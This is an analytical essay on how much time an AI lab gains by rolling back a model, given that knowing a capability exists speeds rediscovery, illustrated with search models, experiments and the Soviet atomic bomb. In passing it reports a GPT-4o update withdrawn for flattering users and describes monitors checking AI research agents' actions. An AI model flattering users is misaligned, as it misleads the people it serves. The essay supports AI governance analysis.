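# How knowing that an AI capability is achievable speeds its rediscovery after a rollback

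## What a rollback removes and what it leaves

In AI development, a rollback returns a model to an earlier saved version and withdraws the later one. A laboratory might do this because the later version behaved badly or was more capable than its developers had prepared for. After the rollback, the people who built the later version still know that it worked and probably remember a good deal about how. Competitors who heard the news also know that it worked. Anyone in either group who tries to reach the same capability again starts from a better position than the original developers did.

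We need to know how much faster the second attempt would be, because that determines how much time a rollback gains. A laboratory that rolls back a dangerous model may gain a year or more if the second attempt takes nearly as long as the first, but only a few weeks if it takes a tenth as long.

### Weights, checkpoints and rollbacks

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights determine what the model outputs for a given input, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* summarizes the steps as building a large computer, using it to train a model to predict text across an enormous body of data, and then applying further techniques to bring out particular abilities. One such technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

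Training a large model takes weeks or months, and hardware fails along the way, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Checkpoints let engineers resume training after a crash and let a company keep older versions of a model. A rollback is therefore technically easy, because the company only has to load an older file. OpenAI did this publicly in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of release because the new version flattered users, and restored the previous version.

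If the laboratory archives the later checkpoint, it can undo the rollback by loading the file again, and nobody has to rediscover anything. A thief who copied the weights before the withdrawal can load them too. Rediscovery matters only when the later weights are gone or locked away so well that nobody can use them.

### What an automated research run produces

The weights are also only one of several things the work produces. In an automated research run, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) propose, carry out and judge experiments with little human help. Suppose the goal is a model that can write long mathematical proofs. The agents try four hundred changes to the training method, and twelve help. They combine the twelve, start a full-scale training run, and get a model that can write such proofs.

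The laboratory now has new weights, the code that produced them, logs of every experiment, and a list of what worked and what failed. It also knows that the capability is achievable. Reverting the weights removes only the new weights. The list of failures is easy to undervalue, but it records 388 dead ends that nobody needs to explore again.

Laboratories already do part of their research this way. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3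 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no measured area had reached full autonomy.

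Anthropic reported these figures about itself and says it used its own models to do the rating. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is consistent with a rising share of AI-led work, but it doesn't confirm the 26 per cent because it measures speed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post about the assessment that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the fully automated run described above is not yet current practice, at least at Anthropic, and people there still hold many of the most important ideas.

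### Four layers of knowledge

What remains after a rollback comes in layers, from thin to thick.

- **Existence knowledge** is knowing only that somebody has achieved the result. In the example: a model can now write long proofs.
- **Direction knowledge** is knowing which general approach achieved it, without the details. For instance: reward the model for proofs that a checking program accepts.
- **The recipe** is the written detail needed to repeat the result, meaning code, settings, data and the order of steps.
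- **Hands-on skill** is ability that people gain by doing the work and never fully write down, such as a sense of whether a training run that has started to misbehave will recover if left alone.

The bare idea of an invention can be enough to prompt someone to reinvent it. Alfred Kroeber, an American anthropologist, called this "stimulus diffusion" in a 1940 article of that title. An invention usually spreads together with the method for making it. Kroeber was interested in cases where something blocks the details and only the idea gets through, so the people who receive it have to devise their own version.

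One of his examples is the Cherokee syllabary. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, could not read English, but he had seen that settlers put marks on paper and that other people could turn the marks back into speech. He had little beyond this existence knowledge. By the usual account, he began with a sign for every word, found that this needed far too many signs, and then settled on one sign per syllable. The work took him about twelve years, and the result resembles English writing only in the shapes of some letters, which stand for quite different sounds. Knowing that writing was possible got him started and presumably kept him going, but it didn't stop him from first trying a sign for every word.

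Kroeber's other well-known case, European porcelain, shows that knowing something can be made does not guarantee quick rediscovery. Europeans had been buying Chinese porcelain in quantity since the sixteenth century, so everyone in the trade knew that it could be made. They could also break a piece and compare it with their own attempts, which gave them more to work with than the knowledge that it existed. It still took about two centuries before a workshop in Saxony produced the hard white kind, around 1708.

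In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) draws a related distinction between data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs to work out the rest.

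Bostrom's data hazards correspond closely to the recipe. His idea hazards cover two layers that need separating after a rollback. The idea of using fission is direction knowledge. In the same passage, Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else succeeds in building one. That is existence knowledge, because it doesn't include an approach. Hands-on skill has no exact counterpart in his scheme. The closest is what he calls a template hazard, which covers implicit information, such as a firm's processes and organisation, that a competitor might imitate.

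The phrase "suitably prepared" is an important qualification. A physicist with a reactor and government backing can make use of the idea of fission, but most people can't. Bostrom aims to catalogue these effects and says that he leaves their sizes open. Estimating them requires evidence about how each layer changes a search for a solution.

### Which layers survive

How much a laboratory keeps depends on what it loses besides the weights.

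| What the laboratory loses | Existence | Direction | Recipe | Hands-on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Survives | Survives | Survives in code and logs | Survives in the staff |
| Weights, code and logs | Survives | Survives in memory | Fragments survive in memory | Survives in the staff |
| Weights, code, logs and staff | Survives | Mostly leaves with the staff | Leaves, in fragments, with the staff | Leaves with the staff |

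Existence knowledge survives in every row, because it fits in a single sentence and can't practically be taken back once managers, investors or journalists have heard it. The bottom row describes a loss only to the laboratory, since researchers who leave usually work elsewhere, quite possibly for a rival.

The table assumes that people did the work. Where AI agents did it, the human layer can hold much less than the written layer. A researcher who directed an AL3 project closely will remember a lot of it. A researcher who wrote a high-level prompt for an AL4 project and then supervised will know the goal, that the agents reached it, and probably the main idea. The agents' reasons for choosing one mixture of training data over another may be recorded only in the logs. If so, deleting the logs sets an automated laboratory back further than an ordinary one. This is an inference from how Epoch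 AI defines the levels, and it would be worth measuring.

An AI agent does not by default carry hands-on experience from one session to the next. That experience lasts if somebody saves the agent's notes or trains a later model on records of its work. In the second case, the skill is stored in the later model's weights, so a rollback that removes those weights also removes the skill. An automated laboratory can therefore quickly lose know-how that a human team would have kept.

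Automated work leaves unusually extensive written records. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, that a monitor checked every action before execution, and that a second monitoring system processed the activity afterwards. Anthropic built these systems for oversight, but as long as it keeps the records, they are also a partial copy of the method for building the capability. Anyone who wanted to delete that method would have to deal with these records too.

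### Three followers

A follower is anyone who tries to reach a result after someone else has. The laboratory that rolled back can also be a follower, if it tries to reproduce its own earlier work.

The staff who built the capability are best placed to rediscover it. If they lost only the weights, they still have all four layers and mostly need to pay for the training and run it again.

A second possible follower is the restored checkpoint, an older model that could work as a research agent directed by that staff. Its weights predate the run, so it knows only what people tell it about the run. They could tell it only that the target is reachable, or also name the approach, or give it whatever code survived. The model is also useful for experiments, because an experimenter can start it twice from the same point, add one sentence the second time, and compare the results.

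A rival who has heard only that a capability was achieved knows the least. Such cases are rarer than one might expect, because announcements tend to reveal more than the bare fact. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. On its logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs that concern. It also attributes new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics to progress on this measure, so a competitor who reads the post learns that the abilities exist and, in broad terms, where they came from.

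METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. McCandlish, whose post ETV Bharat reproduced, wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Rivals therefore know that research at Anthropic has sped up, but not why. This is close to deliberately releasing existence knowledge while withholding the direction and the recipe.

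A rollback may hold back less than it seems to. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Visible redactions and publicly known rollbacks both have this problem.

### What a piece of knowledge is worth

The advantage that a follower gets from a piece of knowledge K is a difference between two times:

value of K = (time to reach the result without K) − (time to reach the result with K)

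As an invented example, suppose a follower with no knowledge of the earlier success would need 24 months. Existence knowledge alone would cut this to 20 months, adding direction knowledge would cut it to 11, adding the recipe to 5, and adding hands-on skill to 4. Existence knowledge is then worth 4 months, direction knowledge a further 9, the recipe 6 and skill 1. The last 4 months are the time it takes to carry out steps that are already known, so no knowledge from the earlier run can remove them. The same calculation works with cost in place of time.

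The recipe's value depends on what the follower already knows. In this example, it saves 6 months for someone who knows the direction but 19 for someone who starts with nothing, because it also supplies the less detailed knowledge, including the direction.

The estimated speedup also depends on the date from which rediscovery time is counted. Without the news that someone had succeeded, some followers would have started years later or never. Counting from the day they set up a project leaves out that delay and understates the value of knowing the capability is achievable. The count should start at the rollback, or for a rival when the news arrives, and the same date should be used for the imagined case without the news.

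The value of knowing that a capability is achievable can also depend on whether it is measured in time or money. A rival who hears of a success may hire twice as many people and buy twice as many chips, and so rediscover the capability months sooner but spend more in total.

Outside a controlled experiment, nobody observes both terms. A government or company runs its project once, either with the knowledge or without it, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate how the other version would have gone.

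## How knowing that a solution exists shortens a search

Both times are easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose a follower has a list of 20 candidate approaches. With probability p, exactly one works, and otherwise none does. The follower has no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Each test takes time c, and we assume for now that tests are always accurate.

News of someone else's success raises p, and p reaches 1 if the follower is certain that the working approach is on its list. With this knowledge, the follower may start a search it would have skipped, continue one it would have quit, look in fewer places, or blame a failed test on a flaw in the test instead of dropping the idea.

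### Starting

If one of the 20 approaches works, it is equally likely to come up in any of the 20 tests, so finding it takes (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 tests on average. This average doesn't depend on p. A searcher who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent and one who has read that somebody succeeded last week both need 10.5 tests on average, provided an approach on the list works and both keep going until they find it. Knowing that a solution exists therefore doesn't speed up a searcher who would never have quit.

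It does change whether the search is worth starting. With probability p the searcher pays for 10.5 tests on average and wins the prize. With probability 1 − p it pays for all 20 and wins nothing. For a list of N approaches, the prize at which the search just breaks even is

break-even prize = c × [p(N + 1)/2 + (1 − p)N] / p

With 20 approaches this is about 57c at p = 0.3 and 10.5c at p = 1. In a hundred such searches at p = 0.3, thirty would succeed after an average of 10.5 tests each, for a total of 315 tests. The other seventy would go through all 20 approaches without success, adding 1,400 tests. That is 1,715 tests for 30 successes, or about 57 per success. More than four-fifths of the tests are on lists with no solution, which a follower who knows that a solution exists can avoid.

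Now suppose ten laboratories value the result at 10c, 20c and so on up to 100c. At p = 0.3, five of them would start searching, and nine would once they learned that the result is achievable. The first success then comes sooner because more laboratories are searching, even though each tests no faster than before. If they search independently, in random order and at the same pace, the first success comes on average after about 3.9 rounds of tests with five laboratories and about 2.5 with nine.

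A follower can know that a solution exists without knowing whether it is on their own list. If they are certain that it exists but only 80 per cent sure that it is on the list, their break-even prize is 15.5c. European potters were in a worse position, because many of them worked on mixtures of clay and ground glass, which never gave hard white porcelain.

The prize may also shrink once somebody else has won it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms that race towards an innovation without knowing how hard it is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the other firm falls behind and is less likely to win. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared, which shortens the time the firm expects to need. Either effect can be larger. In the example, if the prize halves for anyone who comes second, eight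 of the ten laboratories still start after the news, compared with five before it.

Choi offers the model as a possible explanation of why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because revealing it would encourage their rivals. In a rollback, the leader shelves the innovation after rivals have learned of it. They still have evidence that it can be done, and because the leader no longer offers its AI model, rivals could gain at least part of the reward for offering one. But if the leader withdrew the model because it was dangerous, a follower may expect its own version to be worth less too.

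### Not quitting

In the 20-approach example, a search worth starting is worth continuing until something works or every approach has been tried, though a searcher might still run out of money or patience first. Each failure makes it less likely that anything on the list works, but it also leaves fewer approaches to try. At p = 0.3, ten failures lower the chance that a solution exists from 30 to 18 per cent, but they raise the chance that the next test succeeds from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent and lower the break-even prize from 57c to 52c.

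Quitting becomes rational when the search has no fixed end, as in much research, where one can always try another variation. Economists describe the choice between continuing and quitting with a "bandit" model, named after the slot machine. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), each player has a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good or bad. A bad option never pays, while a good one pays at random moments, at an average rate λ (lambda) if the player devotes all its effort to it. The player can't tell a bad option from a good one that hasn't paid yet.

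Call the initial belief that the option is good p. After a time t of full effort without success, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

belief after time t = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The term p·e^(−λt) is the probability that the option is good but has not yet produced a result. The term 1 − p is the probability that it is bad, in which case it never produces one. If p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 a month, a good option takes two months on average to produce a result, and the belief that the option is good falls to 38 per cent after one month without a result, 27 per cent after two, 18 after three and 12 after four.

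For someone who knows that the answer exists, p = 1. The 1 − p term is then zero, and the formula gives 1 however long the search has lasted. Failure lowers a belief only if it is more likely under a rival explanation, and the rival explanation here was that no answer existed. With that ruled out, a searcher who has found nothing in four months has just been unlucky.

Someone who lacks this knowledge should quit when the belief drops to a certain level. For a single searcher, the solution that Keller and colleagues derived puts it at

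cut-off belief = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs]

where s is what the safe option pays, g is what a good risky option pays on average, and μ (mu) is the rate at which the searcher discounts the future divided by λ. Suppose a good risky option pays 25 per cent more than the safe one and the searcher discounts the future by 1 per cent a month. A searcher who cared only about the immediate payoff would want a belief of 80 per cent before trying the risky option at all. A more patient one takes into account that a success would pay off from then on, and continues until the belief is down to about 7 per cent. With λ = 0.5 that takes five months, and by then a good option would have paid with a probability of 92 per cent. The searcher wrongly abandons a good option only 8 per cent of the time.

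If progress is ten times slower, so that a good option takes 20 months on average, and everything else stays the same, the cut-off belief rises to 40 per cent and the searcher reaches it after about eight months. By then a good option has only a one-in-three chance of having worked, so a perfectly rational searcher gives up on a good option two-thirds of the time. Knowing that a solution exists therefore protects against quitting mainly in slow research, where a lack of results is weak evidence and waiting uses up a lot of resources. If a sound idea shows results within weeks, few people abandon it by mistake anyway.

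Competition speeds up the loss of confidence. When several players try the risky option and watch one another, each learns from everyone's failures, so with K players searching at full effort, confidence falls K times as fast. Players who can learn from others also have a reason to leave the searching to them, and Keller and colleagues show that they search too little as a result. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms race to innovate without knowing how easy the innovation is. Without success, they grow pessimistic, spend less and may drop out. For given beliefs, each firm tends to spend more when it has more competitors, but extra competitors also change how quickly beliefs shift, so they can raise or lower spending over time.

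A single breakthrough ends this pessimism in the bandit model, because every player's belief jumps to 1. Keller and colleagues give the example of oil companies that might explore a new site. Once one company finds oil, the others know the site is rich, and they all drill there. The example overstates the effect of a bare announcement, because the companies can see where their competitor struck oil and so get direction knowledge along with existence knowledge. A company that heard only that somebody had found oil somewhere would be less inclined to move its rigs.

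A follower who is certain that an answer exists may still quit, because the answer may take too long to find. Suppose a follower knows that a result is achievable but not whether the project is easy (5 months on average) or hard (50 months), and at first thinks the two equally likely. After twelve months without success, the chance that the project is easy has dropped to 10 per cent and the expected remaining time is 45 months, so many laboratories would stop.

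A rival's success can help even then, which is Choi's point about difficulty. Suppose two laboratories with the same uncertainty work side by side for six months without success. Their combined twelve months of failure again lead each to expect another 45 months of work. If one then succeeds, the other should raise its estimate of the chance that the project is easy to 54 per cent, and its expected remaining time falls to 26 months. The project is no easier than before, but a manager who was about to cancel it with 45 months expected might well continue with 26.

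### Do people persist longer when they think a problem is solvable?

These models assume a searcher who revises beliefs correctly. Real people may not, but the odds of success do affect how long they persist. In *Giving up problem solving* (Payne and Duggan, 2011), participants attempted water-jar problems, which require measuring out a given quantity by pouring water between jars of known sizes. The experimenters told them accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable, and then gave them problems that had no solution. Across three experiments, people spent longer before giving up when the stated chance of a solution was higher. They also spent longer when the problem had more possible states to explore. Both results fit a searcher who weighs the chance of success against the effort of searching.

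Because the problems had no solution, the experiments measure persistence but not how many more solutions the extra effort would have produced if the problems had been solvable. They also suggest that a false claim of success could keep people searching for a solution that doesn't exist.

In a much older experiment, reassurance got children to resume a task they had given up on. Sherman, in *The Effect of Verbal Suggestion Upon Perseverance*, gave 65 children a puzzle box with three levers and told them that the right order would open it, though she had fastened the door from the inside. The children, who were 6 to 16 years old and had IQs from 40 to 89, gave up after 274 seconds on average. Sherman then said that she was sure they could open it and that they had almost done so several times. Every child tried again, for an average of 204 seconds, about three-quarters as long as the first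 attempt.

The children varied a good deal around this average, and 35 of the 65 stopped again within two minutes. Sherman also had no comparison group of children whom she simply asked to try again, so some of the 204 seconds may reflect obedience to an adult. And she told the children that they had nearly succeeded, which is more encouraging than hearing only that the box could open. The experiment supports the idea that assurance restarts a search, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

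Other experiments suggest that people often don't quit even when they should, so knowing that a solution exists would make less difference. *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, which reports five experiments on solvable and unsolvable problems, found that few students quit the unsolvable problem. Most used the maximum number of attempts, even after the experimenters had asked them to reflect on how confident they were.

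In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues studied quitting on a larger scale, with 3,632 people recruited online. Each participant had 100 button presses. A button gave a point with a fixed but unknown probability, and the participant could swap it for a new one at any time but could never return to an old one. The best strategy is to drop a button as soon as its failures equal or outnumber its successes. If it has more successes than failures but has failed at least once, the best choice also depends on how many presses remain. People came fairly close to this strategy overall, but they kept poor buttons for too long. All participants received the same information, that a new button was equally likely to be good or bad, so the experiment can't show whether people persist longer when they know that a good option exists.

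All of these tasks take minutes and demand little of the participants. A laboratory manager has to justify months of salaries and computing to other people, who may lose patience sooner than a student solving an anagram. The manager can cite a reported success elsewhere to persuade them to continue. The quitting effect could therefore well be larger in organisations than in these experiments, though they don't test that.

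Knowing that an answer exists can also make people try less hard if they expect somebody to give it to them. Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017), in *On the prospect of knowing*, had university students look for words in anagrams that had several solutions. Some knew they would see the answers after giving up, and across four experiments this knowledge could reduce persistence. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish its method next month has a similar reason to wait. After a rollback the leader is less likely to publish, so its rivals have less reason to wait.

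### Looking in fewer places

Direction knowledge shortens the list of approaches to test. If the follower learns which of the 20 approaches works, it needs one test instead of an average of 10.5, and the break-even prize falls from 10.5c to c. Every follower benefits, including those who would have started anyway and never quit.

Even a vague hint can greatly shorten a search. With n approaches left, the average number of tests is (n + 1)/2. A hint that cuts the list from 20 to 5 therefore saves an average of 7.5 tests, compared with 9.5 for a complete answer. The circumstances of a discovery can provide such hints unintentionally. If a small company with few chips achieved the result, a follower can move the approaches that need enormous computing power to the bottom of the list. If that rules out half of the original 20, the average search takes 5.5 tests.

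The calendar time this saves depends on how many tests the follower can run at once. Suppose each test takes a week and the follower already knows that one approach works.

| How the follower searches | Without direction knowledge | With direction knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 10.5 weeks, 10.5 tests | 1 week, 1 test |
| Five tests at a time | 2.5 weeks, 12.5 tests | 1 week, 1 test |
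| All 20 at once | 1 week, 20 tests | 1 week, 1 test |
| Three dependent parts, 20 options each, 20 tests at a time | 3 weeks, 60 tests | 1 week, 1 test |

A laboratory that can run all 20 tests at once finishes in a week with or without direction knowledge, which saves it 19 tests' worth of computing but no time. This matters for automated research because AI agents make it easier to run many experiments at once. In the earlier example of agents that try 400 changes to a training method, the list of 388 failures would save a great deal of computing, but little time if the laboratory could test all 400 at once.

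The last row of the table differs because its tests depend on one another. The solution has three parts, and the laboratory can test options for the second part only on a system that already has the correct first part. Each part takes a week even if the laboratory tests all its options at once. A follower who knows all three parts can build them into one system and test it once, which saves two weeks and 59 tests. A follower who knows only the first part saves one week and 20 tests. With ten dependent parts, full direction knowledge would save nine weeks.

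A laboratory could try to avoid the chain by testing every combination at once. With three parts of 20 options each, that would take 8,000 tests to save two weeks, and with ten parts it would take about ten trillion. So parallel testing can replace direction knowledge when the options are independent, but when they build on one another, it soon becomes impractical as the number of parts grows.

The distinction between saving computing and saving time also matters less when chips are scarce. A laboratory with room for only five tests at a time can't run enough at once to match the third row of the table, but it can use whatever computing it saves on one search for another. Almost any laboratory could do something else sooner if it saved 95 per cent of the computing for a search.

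### Blaming the test

So far every test has given the right answer. Real experiments often fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the idea, such as a bug in the code, a badly chosen setting or a trial run too small to show the effect. Suppose a test misses a working idea 60 per cent of the time but never passes one that doesn't work. Bayes' rule then gives

belief after a failed test = 0.6 × prior / (0.6 × prior + 1 − prior)

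where the prior is the belief before the test. Take a researcher who gives an approach a 10 per cent chance of working. After one failed test the chance is 0.06/0.96, or about 6 per cent. Another researcher has heard, from a source who is usually right, that a rival succeeded with this approach, and starts at 90 per cent. After the same failure that researcher is at 0.54/0.64, or about 84 per cent.

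The two researchers have seen the same result, but the first should conclude that the idea is probably wrong, and the second that something probably went wrong with the test. The first would put the probability that a repeat of the test succeeds at 2.5 per cent, and the second would put it at 34 per cent. Repeating the test is therefore worthwhile for the first only if success is worth at least 40c, while for the second it need only be worth about 3c.

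Knowing only that a solution exists gives much less protection of this kind. If the follower knows only that one of the 20 approaches works, each starts with a 5 per cent chance of being the right one. A failed test lowers that to about 3 per cent, so it makes sense to try the next approach. The knowledge becomes useful after all 20 have failed once. A searcher who began at p = 0.3 now puts the chance that anything on the list works at about 20 per cent, and the chance that a second pass would succeed at about 8 per cent. A searcher who knows that one of them works puts the second pass's chance of success at 40 per cent, the same as for the first.

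Unreliable tests also make direction knowledge more valuable. A follower who knows only that one approach works, and cycles through the list until a test succeeds, needs 40.5 tests on average, because each pass misses the working approach 60 per cent of the time. A follower who knows which approach works can keep retesting it and needs 2.5 tests on average. Direction knowledge saves 38 tests here, compared with 9.5 when tests are perfect.

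The same confidence makes a researcher slower to give up if the information is wrong. The researcher who started at 90 per cent needs five failed tests before the belief drops below 50 per cent, and one who started at 99 per cent needs nine. The money spent on those tests is wasted if the rumour named the wrong approach, or if the approach works only with something that the rival has and the follower lacks, such as a particular set of training data.

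## Deciding to start: the Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima

In the simple model, news of a success matters most to people who would otherwise not have started. The Soviet atomic bomb looks like an example. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Joseph Stalin turned a small research project into a crash programme, and on 29 August 1949 his scientists tested their own bomb. But Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years and had supplied the design, so we need to separate the effect of the news from that of the spying.

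### A small project with good information

The Soviet Union had strong nuclear physicists before the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction between 1939 and 1941 and estimated how much material a bomb would need. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) adds that a Leningrad institute had built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for nuclear experiments. These physicists were "suitably prepared" in Bostrom's sense, but most of the work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

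A gap in the literature gave Soviet scientists one hint about the American project. By the usual account, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a provincial library early in 1942 and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and the field's leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the same inference by Soviet scientists to 1940. Either way, they could infer only that the Americans thought a bomb was worth attempting, not that one was possible.

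Spies supplied much more. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years. Its report convinced Winston Churchill and, through American scientists, helped to convince Franklin Roosevelt. A Soviet agent in London got it to Moscow that autumn, but nobody there acted on it. According to Holloway, this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, a KGB officer recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on "work which had no future". In the model, even an excellent report hardly raises p, the estimated chance that a solution exists, if the reader distrusts its source.

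In September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge, although he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to help in the war. Ord estimates that the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and the Nuclear Museum calls the wartime programme "puny" beside the American one. Holloway estimates that it had grown to at most about a thousand people by early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400, including support staff.

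By then Kurchatov had seen a great deal of intelligence, including a batch of about 3,000 pages that he reviewed in 1944. He had known since March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, was passing on details. Nobody had yet exploded a bomb, so the Soviets had direction knowledge and a growing part of the recipe before anyone had existence knowledge. Yet their project was still the size of a large institute.

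### Two weeks after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee on the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum, show more than 600,000 people in the project:

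- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe
- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 in construction
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants.

That is around 600 times Holloway's estimate for early 1945. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that the number might be as high as 460,000.

Ord counts the fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to "a single bit of information". Before Hiroshima, governments didn't know even roughly what a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades. A government that committed too little would get no weapon for what it had spent. Once a bomb had gone off, governments knew that a large enough effort would produce one. This is the break-even calculation from the simple model, with p increased to 1.

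But Hiroshima made a bomb seem more valuable as well as more achievable. The bomb was more destructive than the Soviets had expected, and Stalin worried that the Americans would use their monopoly to shape the postwar settlement. The war was also ending, which freed people and factories. We can partly discount this explanation, because Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 people in the same month that Germany surrendered. It is harder to tell how much the Soviet decision depended on the bomb seeming more valuable and how much on it seeming more achievable.

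The Soviet decision to build a hydrogen bomb offers a rough check, because it came before anyone had proved that the weapon could work. In the summer of 1949 a conference of Soviet physicists concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would build one. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. The announcement may not explain all of the timing, because Beria had been busy with the first atomic test in the summer, and that test was now over. Even so, fear of being left without the weapon could apparently move the Soviet leadership without proof that it could be built, and that fear was probably a large part of the response to Hiroshima too.

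Ord also attributes the smaller expansion of the Soviet program in 1942 to knowledge that a bomb was feasible. That seems to overstate what the Soviet government knew at the time. It had learned that other countries were trying to build a bomb, but none had yet succeeded.

### What else the Soviets had

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, commissioned the report to establish what his scientists could and couldn't discuss. It explained which ways of making bomb material had worked but left out key technical details. A country without spies could have learned a great deal from it about which methods to pursue.

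The Soviets already knew most of what was in the Smyth Report. Ord judges that it served them mainly as confirmation of espionage reports that they did not fully trust. That confirmation could have mattered a good deal to a government whose security chief had suspected a trap, since the Americans were now telling everyone the same thing. The editors also accidentally revealed a problem when they cut a sentence about an unexpected difficulty in the American reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and realised that the difficulty was important, much as Bostrom would predict of an attempt at concealment.

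The stolen material also showed how to build the bomb. Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. This must have used up some of the time the spies had saved.

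According to Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so on those estimates the spies saved between sixteen months and a little over three years. Carnegie Quarterly's account notes that Soviet research had come a long way by 1941 and that Soviet scientists later developed thermonuclear weapons independently. These are good reasons to believe that they would have succeeded without spies, but they don't fix a date, so the estimate is an informed judgement.

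Ord reports a more common estimate of one to two years, citing the historian Richard Rhodes for the upper figure. Rhodes's main reason is that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. That gave them a 29-month head start, but a wartime laboratory with a few dozen people couldn't do much with it.

A design also saves no time while the builders are waiting for something else, and the Soviets were waiting for uranium. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a trust under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where theirs would come from, and they found the large deposits in their zone of Germany only in 1946. Before that, Khariton had tracked down about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated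 that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. This one lucky find may therefore have saved nearly as much time as the whole espionage effort did by the lower estimates, although it may not have brought the bomb forward by the full year.

Stalin's power to coerce also mattered. Gordin points out that Stalin could push an impoverished economy towards a single goal without civilian unrest, and could take heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe. Labour camp prisoners did manual work. The scientists were frightened. A story went round that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, then used the same list to hand out medals. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story reflects how the scientists saw their position.

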